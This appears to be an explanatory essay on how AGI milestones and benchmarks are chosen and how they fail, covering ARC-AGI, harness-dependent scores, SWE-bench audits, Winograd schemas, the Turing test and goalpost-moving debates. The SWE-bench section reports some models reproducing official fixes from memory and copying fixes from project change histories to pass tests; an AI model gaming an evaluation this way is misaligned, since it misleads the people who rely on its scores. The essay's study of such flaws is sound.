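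Even with more people, the method measures how much forecasters expect to learn, which depends on their existing beliefs. Someone who is wrong about how AI develops may give a high score to an irrelevant event. McCaslin and colleagues plan to check from 2030, as the questions resolve, whether people change their minds as they predicted. Larger samples are possible in the meantime. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) asked users of the forecasting site for the probability of extinction with and without each of four of the most informative events.

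### Tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines

Another approach relies less on opinion and starts with tasks on which people and machines can be compared directly. Davis described this principle in 2016, in the paper on science questions that he later mentioned to AI Impacts. School science exams are a poor test of a computer's understanding because it may find the answers in a textbook or online. He therefore suggested questions whose answers are so obvious that hardly anyone writes them down. One of his questions was when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again.

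Published questions can end up in training data, as LeCun's question about the table may have done. In 2019, François Chollet, then a Google researcher, tried to avoid this by using new puzzles that contain no words. He argued that we should judge intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, because a high score on a familiar task may show only that the system has practiced it a lot.

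His test is now called ARC-AGI-1. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill each closed shape with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. This requires only knowledge that psychologists think we have from infancy, such as what counts as an object. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds per puzzle.

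The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that tried combinations of human-written operations. Training language models on more text helped little. The breakthrough came in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives o3 a score of 53.0% in May 2025. The foundation argues that its test was the only one at the time to show exactly when this new ability appeared. The foundation has an interest in promoting its own test, but the long period of low scores does make the sudden rise easier to interpret. A forecaster who thought models could only repeat patterns from their training data should have shortened her timeline.

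Version 2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning or applying several rules at once. People needed about five minutes per puzzle. o3 scored only 3.0%, and the foundation did not treat scores below 5% as meaningful. Leading models have since improved greatly on this version too.

The foundation suspects that some of the improvement came from practice. A company can have a model write new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, and it can repeat this millions of times. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC's own colour codes, 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. This suggests that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training, but not that anyone meant to cheat.

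Version 3 came out in March 2026 and, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), was the first major change of format since 2019. It consists of simple video games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can use a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to explore, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. Most of the games are private, and the foundation made them different from the public ones so that practising on the public games would help less.

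The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If people need 10 actions to finish a level, an AI system that needs 20 scores 25% for that level, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A cap limits the reward for beating people. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1 to 5 in a five-level game. A system that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

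At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The foundation contrasts such scores with a human success rate of 100%, but it kept only the games that at least two of the ten people who tried them finished, so the average person may not be able to win every game. The human number of actions is also roughly the median among those who completed the level, which leaves out everyone who got stuck, so models are compared with fairly successful players.

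### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember.

With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the history gets too long, a process called compaction replaces it with something shorter. If the model works out on move 12 that touching a red block resets the level but doesn't write this down, it may have to discover it again with the Standard harness.

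Memory made much more difference than extra reasoning. With the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the Provider Adapter, it never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning set to "none". The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter.

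OpenAI had already noticed the effect of memory in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how keeping the model's reasoning and turning on compaction helped GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake too. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

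The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all play under the same conditions. For comparing a model with people, the Provider Adapter seems fairer, since people remember what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to win with the Standard harness. This requirement is strict, because a person who forgot everything except her notes after each move would probably do worse too.

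The foundation had good reason to distrust harnesses, however. In one game, a harness from outside researchers raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another the same harness left it at 0%. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that scores from such a harness measure the cleverness of its builders. The foundation at first refused to use any harness for its official scores, but it now plans to publish results from both of its own harnesses. The objection is weaker for the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's own reasoning and doesn't supply strategies for the games.

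Astra's efficiency surprised the foundation, which had expected even a system able to win the games to need many more actions than people. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, roughly 20 times what the foundation paid a person who completed one. Under the expert panel's definition, AGI can cost at most five times as much as human labour.

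Greg Kamradt of the foundation, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, described the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". His colleague Mike Knoop wrote that they lacked the evidence to call Astra AGI. Both statements can be true, because the games have fixed rules and a definite end, and the foundation had said at launch that winning them would not prove that a system was AGI. A forecaster who had expected machines to need many years to learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people should shorten her timeline considerably, but less so if she suspects that companies have trained their models on imitations of the games, a risk the foundation had warned about.

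Choosing tasks because machines currently fail at them may pick out skills that AGI doesn't need for any useful job. As we saw with HumanSightBench, it can also make AI look generally worse than it is. When a model succeeds at one of these tasks, researchers learn that one gap has closed, but not which gaps remain.

### Starting from a theory of human abilities

Psychologists already have lists of human cognitive abilities, and *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, uses one. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It bases its list of the abilities this includes on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which grew out of a century of intelligence testing. Psychologists gave people many different tests and grouped the underlying abilities by which scores tended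 to rise and fall together.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten abilities:

- general knowledge;
- reading and writing;
- mathematics;
- reasoning about new problems;
- working memory;
- storing long-term memories;
- retrieving long-term memories accurately;
- visual processing;
- auditory processing;
- speed.

Each ability is worth 10 points, divided among narrower tests. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both got zero for storing long-term memories, because they couldn't keep learning from experience after training.

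Adding up the points understates the importance of that zero. A system that was perfect at everything else would score 90%, yet it would be like a new employee who forgot each day's training overnight. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that a high total could hide such a crippling weakness. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give zero. That may be too harsh, since a system can partly make up for poor memory by rereading its notes, but it is closer to the idea that AGI needs all ten abilities.

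The total score is also a poor guide to dates. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher. If progress continued at that rate, AI would reach 100% in early 2029. But the ability to store memories did not improve at all between the two models, so the trend can't be used to predict when it will.

A deeper objection is that the theory describes differences between people. Someone with a large vocabulary usually reasons fairly well too, so an examiner can learn a lot about her from a few tests. AI systems have much stranger combinations of strengths, and one that can prove a theorem may be unable to count the rings in a picture. Psychologists also had no reason to test for abilities that nearly every adult has, but machines may lack some of them. The list omits physical skills, and nothing on it directly measures whether a system can do a job.

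Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, published in March 2026, has a different list of ten abilities: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions such as planning and resisting distractions, problem solving, and social cognition. Researchers would give the same tasks to an AI system and a representative sample of adults, then report how the system compares with people on each ability instead of combining the results into a single total. A model might do better than almost everyone at reasoning but worse than almost everyone at learning.

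This profile needs good tests, which didn't exist for several of the abilities. DeepMind therefore launched a competition to create tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Until those tests are ready, the framework can't give forecasters much new evidence about how near AGI is.

The ARC Prize Foundation would probably object to both lists. It defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently, so the abilities a system has today matter less than how quickly it can gain new ones. The approaches overlap in practice, because a system that can't store memories can't keep a new skill. A forecaster using either definition should pay most attention to a system's weakest necessary ability.

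## Why does a test often fall before the ability it stands for?

Even when researchers choose a milestone carefully, they usually end up with a test that a machine may pass without having the ability they care about. In *Toward Better AI Milestones* (Second Thoughts, 2023), software engineer Steve Newman observed that such proxies are often unexpectedly easy for AI, whereas progress on driving, which is a real job, has repeatedly fallen short of predictions.

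Suppose the ability is enough to pass the test, but a shortcut would also work. Then:

date the test falls = the earlier of (date of the ability, date of the first shortcut)

A test falls by the time AI gains the ability it stands for, and sooner if somebody finds a way to pass without that ability. Researchers often look for such shortcuts without meaning to, because they get credit for anything that raises a published score.

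Shortcuts also make a pass weaker evidence of the ability. Suppose an examiner thinks a candidate has a 20% chance of having some ability, and that candidates with the ability pass 95% of the time. If only 2% of people without the ability can pass, a pass raises the examiner's estimate to 92%. But if a machine without the ability has a 60% chance of passing by a shortcut, a pass raises the estimate only to 28%.

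### Chess and the bar exam

A computer can play chess well mostly by searching, although chess once looked like a good proxy for reasoning because good players have to think ahead and the results are easy to score. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on. It scores the last positions it reaches using rules of thumb, such as counting a queen as nine pawns, then works backwards, assuming that each side always chooses its best move. With about 35 legal moves per turn, looking four turns ahead means checking 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, positions. This is feasible for a computer but not for a person, and the method doesn't help with planning a holiday, which also takes thinking ahead.

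Newman argued that GPT-4 passed the bar exam because it was trained on a massive library of text, even though it lacked the memory, reliable extended reasoning and factual accuracy that a lawyer needs. An exam question also contains all the facts of the case, so the candidate doesn't have to get them from a confused client or remember them a month later. Newman described GPT-4's success as memorising, which is probably too strong, since the model still had to apply legal rules to the facts in each question. But he is right that a lawyer's work requires abilities the exam doesn't test.

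*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so an examiner needs very few questions to catch the mistake. The paper uses the term "keystone" for the smallest set of questions that catches every human misunderstanding of a concept. A machine may misunderstand the concept in a way that no person would, and then it can answer every keystone question correctly and still fail elsewhere.

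"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But even after a correct definition, they failed about 40% of the time when producing or editing an example, and they misclassified more than a quarter of the examples they were given. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly identified them as not rhyming.

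These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates are out of date. The paper also assumes that a person who can define a concept can use it, but many people who could define a Shakespearean sonnet couldn't write one.

### The trophy and the suitcase

Most people play chess badly, and that doesn't make them less intelligent. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, wanted a test that nearly everyone finds easy, and around 2010 he proposed one based on an example by Terry Winograd. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known one, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big. Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Etzioni's question for Alexa was a version of this.

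Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern gave careful reasons for trusting their test in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). A program that always chooses the nearest noun will be right about one sentence in each pair and wrong about the other, so it will score about 50% when the examiners pick one of the two at random. They also rejected sentences whose answers common associations would give away. In a sentence about a racing car passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program could choose the racing car by associating it with speed, so they replaced the car with a delivery truck. They called the result "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge amount of text would probably not help much.

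At first they seemed to be right. In the only contest, held in 2016, the best program scored 58%, and NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge* records that nobody won a prize. Most of the other contestants had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples, which was useless for new questions.

The test fell three years later. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best score on the standard set of 273 sentences reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November, compared with about 95% for people. Large amounts of text had helped after all, because the successful programs used language models trained on them, usually with extra training on similar sentences. One common method is to replace the pronoun with each noun in turn and compare the probabilities. After "doesn't fit", a good language model gives "because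 the trophy is too big" a higher probability than "because the suitcase is too big".

Some researchers had predicted this. In 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds and machines, warned Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. The same year, the language researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably solve the test. Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, later built the first program to do much better than chance.

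Kocijan's co-authors included Marcus, as well as Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped to design the test. They concluded that solving the schemas did not show common sense. In 37 of the 273 sentences, simple associations gave away the answer. For example, people talk about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees. When other researchers corrected for such clues, for lenient scoring and for answers in the training data, the programs did significantly worse.

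The paper also criticises the original reasoning. The designers never had a solid argument that a program needed common sense to pass, and they wrongly assumed that a computer must solve the problem the way people do. Their sentences covered few areas of everyday knowledge, with hardly anything on needlework or farming. They also chose questions that were easy to mark over ones that required an explanation. Kocijan and colleagues instead suggest free-form questions about long documents, similar to the story test Davis described to AI Impacts.

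The schemas were a poor proxy, but their defeat still mattered to forecasters because the method that beat them, learning from raw text, also produced GPT-3 the next year and GPT-4 in 2023. Chess search had no comparable success outside games. When a test falls, even a poor one, it is therefore worth finding out what else the winning method can do.

### Meeting the wording and nothing more

Sometimes a machine reaches a milestone through a degenerate solution, which meets the milestone's wording without showing the ability behind it. If the milestone is the first published book of fiction by a computer, a program called Racter reached it in 1984 with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, 120 pages of stories, poems and imaginary conversations. Newman quotes a passage about a jackal watching a crow, which includes the question "Will the jackal eat the crow?" Newman thinks the book would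 probably never have found a publisher if a person had written it.

Newman's other example concerns open-source software, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. The milestone might be that a maintainer, someone who looks after such a project, accepts a change without knowing that an AI system made it. A simple program could reach this milestone by correcting a spelling mistake in the documentation. Doing so without human help would be an achievement, but it would not show that the program could do a software engineer's job.

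Any milestone worded as "the first time an AI does X" can also be reached by luck. If a program has a 1% chance of success on each try and makes 300 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A milestone that requires a certain success rate is harder to reach by luck. Newman similarly argues that the first few new theorems and scientific discoveries might be flukes, but a series of them in different fields would be strong evidence.

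### Testing Newman's criteria on software tickets

To avoid these problems, Newman proposed that a good milestone should:

- be clearly defined, unambiguous and easy to evaluate;
- indicate real impact on the economy and society;
- relate directly to the question of interest, instead of using an easier proxy;
- not be open to degenerate solutions.

One of Newman's suggested milestones measures the percentage of open tickets in open-source projects that an AI system can resolve without help. Tickets, also called issues, are requests for improvements, which many of these projects list publicly. They range from fixing a typo in an error message to work that would take experts years.

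This does well on the second and third criteria, because the tickets are real work that somebody wants done. It is weaker on the other two, because maintainers sometimes reject good changes they didn't ask for, and fixing a typo counts as much as a year's work unless someone weights the tickets by difficulty.

Newman noticed a more serious problem. Progress in AI removes the easy tickets from the pool. Suppose a group of projects receives 100 tickets a day. AI can do 20 of them and finishes each in a day, while people take 100 days to finish each of the others. At any time there are about 20 open tickets that AI can do (20 × 1) and 8,000 that it can't (80 × 100), so AI can do 0.25% of the open pool. If AI improves until it can do 80 of every 100 new tickets, the pool will have 80 that it can do and 2,000 that it can't. The measure rises to only 3.8%, even though AI now does most of the new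 tickets. Newman calls milestones like this "self-polluting".

David Glazer, who commented on Newman's draft, suggested measuring the share of closed tickets that AI resolved without help. In the example, this share would rise from 20% to 80%, as it should. But it measures all widely available AI tools together, after people have adopted them, so it can't be used to assess a new model. It could also rise without any improvement in AI if people filed more trivial requests because AI could handle them cheaply.

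Newman also considered using a fixed collection of old tickets but foresaw two problems. The solutions would have to be judged without asking the maintainers, and the answers might end up in AI systems' training data. The SWE-bench tests, which use old tickets this way, have had both problems.

### What went wrong with SWE-bench

The original SWE-bench came out in 2023. In each problem, a model gets a real ticket and the project's code from before someone resolved it. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. Some of those tests should fail before the fix and pass after it, and others check that the rest of the program still works. In 2024 OpenAI paid for a more careful version, SWE-bench Verified. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

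OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the ticket never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail.

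The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with, which comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. If all of those were impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, so better models had little room to score higher.

Some models also had prior knowledge of the problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning referred to details from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the problems. All three, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, could reproduce parts of some problems or their official fixes, and Gemini could do so when given only a problem's identification number.

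OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The next day, a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, warned against it, based on an audit of 100 random problems done partly with Claude. Many of the tests were too lenient. One task was to let people register without an email address, but its tests always supplied one. Another test required the wrong answer that 3 is one of the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4.

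Later in 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. After AI agents examined these, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

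Leading models' scores on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if models had gone from failing every broken task to passing them all, that would explain only about 30 of the 57 points. The rest of the gain must have come from sound tasks, though not necessarily because the models got better at programming. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models were copying fixes from the projects' change histories.

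OpenAI ran both audits, and it competes with other developers on these scores. But it was criticising a test it had created and another it had recommended, and the LessWrong audit also found many faults in Pro. OpenAI's finding that the tests contain many errors is therefore fairly credible, although the exact percentages depend on what its reviewers counted as broken.

Over-strict tests make models look less capable than they are, while lenient tests and leaked answers make them look more capable. A forecaster can't assume that these errors cancel out. Developers can also practise for a test without seeing its answers, as the ARC Prize Foundation suspected they had done with its puzzles. The score then rises faster than the wider ability.

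### Whether many imperfect tests add up

SWE-bench had more checking than most benchmarks get. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

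One of the review's examples is AIME, a mathematics competition that does not allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score does not show that a model can handle awkward ones. A benchmark may still be valid even if its designers never argued that it was, but then the forecaster has to find the argument herself.

Passing one flawed test proves little, but a machine that passes many different ones probably has some general ability, provided that no single shortcut works for all of them. The machine in the earlier example had a 60% chance of passing one test by a shortcut. If it needed an independent shortcut for each of 12 tests, its chance of passing them all would be 0.6¹², or 0.2%. A machine with the ability would have a 95% chance of passing each test, so its chance of passing all 12 would be 0.95¹², or 54%. Passing all 12 would then be very strong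 evidence of the ability.

In practice, models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared 96 versions of leading models that had scores on all 12 benchmarks it studied. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79 (1 would mean that both ranked the models in exactly the same order). A single dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks that require tools, and they correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. These correlations are hard to explain if models pass each test by an unrelated trick.

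*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one dominant dimension, which explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. But it used data from Artificial Analysis, as Zhu's study did, so the two results are not independent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one dimension explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Yet it found almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming test and a hard general-knowledge test, though that correlation may be based on only a few models.

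The common dimension may reflect something other than general intelligence. Newer models tend to be better at everything, partly because developers work on many skills at once, and Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half of the variation along this dimension. Developers who train models for one popular test probably train them for the others too. Zhu also did not check whether his economic benchmarks predict how useful a model is to an employer.

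A standard formula from psychology shows what adding more tests can achieve. If n tests have an average correlation of r, the reliability of their combined score is:

reliability = n × r / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

With r at 0.79, one test has a reliability of 0.79 and 12 together have 0.98. The combined score is a very precise measure of whatever the tests share, but the formula can't identify what that is. If none of the 12 requires a model to remember what it learned last week, adding another dozen like them won't show whether it can. A forecaster who already knows a model's scores on such tests will learn more from a test whose results those scores predict badly, such as the visual puzzles that people find easy.

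## When is moving the goalposts a mistake, and when is it a correction?

Two designers of the Winograd schemas had good reasons to conclude that solving them did not show common sense, but people who had watched AI pass one test after another had heard similar conclusions before. Moving the goalposts means changing what counts as success, or as evidence, after a system has passed the original test. AI enthusiasts have long accused sceptics of doing this, and some sceptics now make the same accusation against enthusiasts.

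### The AI effect

The complaint that critics move the goalposts is almost as old as AI research. Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of AI, that whenever a computer did something new, such as play good draughts, critics replied that this wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler had made the same point in about 1970: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Researchers call this habit the AI effect.

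People often misquote Tesler as saying that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which changes his meaning. Hardly anyone now calls a route planner AI, but only the label has changed. That affects timelines only if people also stop treating the achievement as evidence about AGI.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, is often cited as a sceptic whom events proved wrong. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he mocked the field's predictions by pointing out that chess programs could not yet play even amateur chess. In 1967 he lost to Mac Hack, an MIT program. Dreyfus replied that he had only described the programs of 1965 and had never said that computers couldn't play chess. This was true, but he had also argued that good players rely on a sense of the whole board that programs lacked, so his readers could reasonably have expected good chess programs to take longer.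 Because he had given no date and no standard of play, nobody could show whether he had moved the goalposts.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. After IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He compared playing chess without thought to flying without flapping your wings.

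Hofstadter had himself described the AI effect. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites his view that once machines have a skill, people dismiss it as mechanical to keep humans special. He could be accused of doing the same with chess, but he admitted that his prediction had been wrong, and Deep Blue did play chess without being able to talk about poetry. He has also changed his mind in the other direction, saying in a 2023 interview that large language models had made some of his core beliefs collapse, which he found traumatic.

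Often nobody has moved the goalposts. If one critic names chess as the test and another names cooking, the first may stop objecting after AI masters chess while the second continues. This can make "the sceptics" seem to have changed their test. The charge is fair only if a particular person accepted a test before AI passed it and rejected it afterwards.

### How a machine passed the Turing test

When Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950, he predicted that in about 50 years a machine would be able to pass as human to an average questioner at least 30% of the time after five minutes of typed conversation.

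Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, have run some of the most careful versions of the Turing test. In their first two studies, each judge talked to either a person or a machine and decided which it was. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reported that judges took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games with its best instructions, compared with 66% for real people. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), GPT-4's figure was 54% in five-minute conversations. That title overstates the result, because judges recognised real people 67% of the time and so could still tell the two apart to some extent.

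Turing's original version is harder for the machine, because the judge questions a person and a machine at the same time and has to decide which is the person. In March 2025 the same laboratory reported results for this version. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. The conversations again lasted five minutes. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026.

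| Study | Judge talks to | Best model taken for human | Real people taken for human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One person or machine | GPT-4, 49.7% | 66% |
| 2024 | One person or machine | GPT-4, 54% | 67% |
| 2025 | A person and a machine together | GPT-4.5, 73% | 27%, against GPT-4.5 |

GPT-4.5's score of 73% easily met Turing's standard. But a perfect imitation of a person would score 50% in the last version, so the higher score also shows that the judges had a mistaken idea of how people chat. The researchers had told the model to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, and without this persona it scored about 36%. The persona didn't make the model better at reasoning, so much of the difference between failing and passing came from its manner.

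The earlier studies had already suggested this. In 2023, the judges based their decisions mainly on linguistic style (35%) and on social and emotional traits (27%). They took ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that mostly turns a person's statements into questions, for a human in 22% of games, and GPT-3.5, which could write computer programs and summarise a contract, in 20%. A test on which ELIZA does as well as GPT-3.5 is a poor measure of intelligence, and Jones and Bergen published that result more than a year before GPT-4.5 passed.

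Several critics had rejected the test even earlier, including Marcus in 2014 and Etzioni in 2020, so neither of them moved the goalposts when GPT-4.5 passed it. Marcus rejected it after a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of the judges at a London event. He proposed instead to test whether a program could watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it, and he was still using a version of that test 12 years later.

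The result should still have affected some timelines. A program that could stay in character for five minutes while discussing whatever a stranger brought up was far beyond the chatbots of 2014. Anyone who had expected this to take until 2050 was wrong about something, even if they now think less of the test.

### The claim that AGI has already arrived

Scientific American's article opens with a thought experiment from the writer's friend, who said that if people in 1995 could evaluate today's AI, most would call its intelligence humanlike or perhaps superhuman. This is a strong argument because those judges could not have adjusted their standards to keep ahead of the machines. But they would also be unfamiliar with the ways such systems fail. They might revise their opinion after working with one for a month, and that would be a fair correction.

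Four academics at UC San Diego, from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, made a more careful case in *Nature* in February 2026. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, conclude that it does. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They then argue that people demand more of machines than of one another:

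- No person knows everything or can do every job, so we shouldn't require a machine to.
- People have false memories and state them confidently, so AI's confident errors don't disqualify it.
- Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so a system doesn't need a working body.
- A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as an equally strong player who took one, so slow learning doesn't matter.
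- We judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.

Johnson, writing for the university, describes the three levels of evidence that Chen and colleagues use. The first is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. Chen and colleagues think leading models have reached the first two, and that this is already more than we ask of a person before calling her intelligent.

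Philosophers replied within hours in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story noticed that the definition in Chen and colleagues' commentary seems to change partway through. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics mention tasks that involve movement, they say that requiring such tasks is human-centred bias. Story wrote that an alien that could only communicate by radio might be very intelligent but wouldn't fit their original definition. If he is right, the commentary itself moved the goalposts nearer.

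Tim Maudlin objected to judging machines and people by the same behaviour. In principle, an enormous table listing a good reply to every possible message could hold a perfect conversation without being intelligent. He compared the problem to recognising fruit. In a grocery shop, a glance is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If you knew that many people had spent years making convincing fake fruit, you would look harder, and that would not be prejudice. Engineers have trained AI systems on vast amounts of human writing to produce text like ours, so fluent text is weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person.

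This is a good reason to examine machines more closely, but it can't justify ignoring the results. Maudlin said that no performance could persuade him unless he also knew something about how the system worked. That position is consistent for someone interested in intelligence itself. It is less useful to a forecaster who defines AGI by the work it can do, because a system that did nearly all work would qualify regardless of how it did it.

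Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make both objections in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a reply they published in *Nature*. They point out that pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, even new ones, and nobody concluded that pigeons could reason. They also describe an experiment in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models stayed confident. The experiment is better evidence than the pigeons, because many jobs require knowing when you might be wrong.

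Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse the other side of weakening the definition. They say AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, and that people later redefined it as high benchmark scores or economically useful work. But the economic definition is about as old as the term. When the physicist Mark Gubrud introduced it in 1997, he described systems usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.

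Much of this dispute comes from different definitions. Chen and colleagues compare AI with an individual, who has general intelligence but could not do most of the jobs in her town. The definition of AGI in the introduction is much more demanding. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the commentary, answers the commentary's title question with yes in one sense, no in another, and "it's complicated". The Forecasting Research Institute's experts could accept the commentary's conclusion and keep their median of 2050, because they were forecasting something else.

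### Changing the definition, the test or the weight

When someone is accused of moving the goalposts, it helps to ask whether they changed the definition of AGI, the test for an unchanged definition, or the weight they give to a test that a system has passed.

Changing the definition of AGI changes the question, so the old and new forecasts can't be compared. There can be good reasons to change it. As Toner has argued, "AGI" was a useful word when people only needed it to contrast with programs that did a single job, such as filtering spam. Today's systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so people have had to work out what they meant. But if a forecaster adopts a stricter definition and then gives a later date, the later date isn't evidence that AI is progressing more slowly. She should also say what date she would now give under the old definition.

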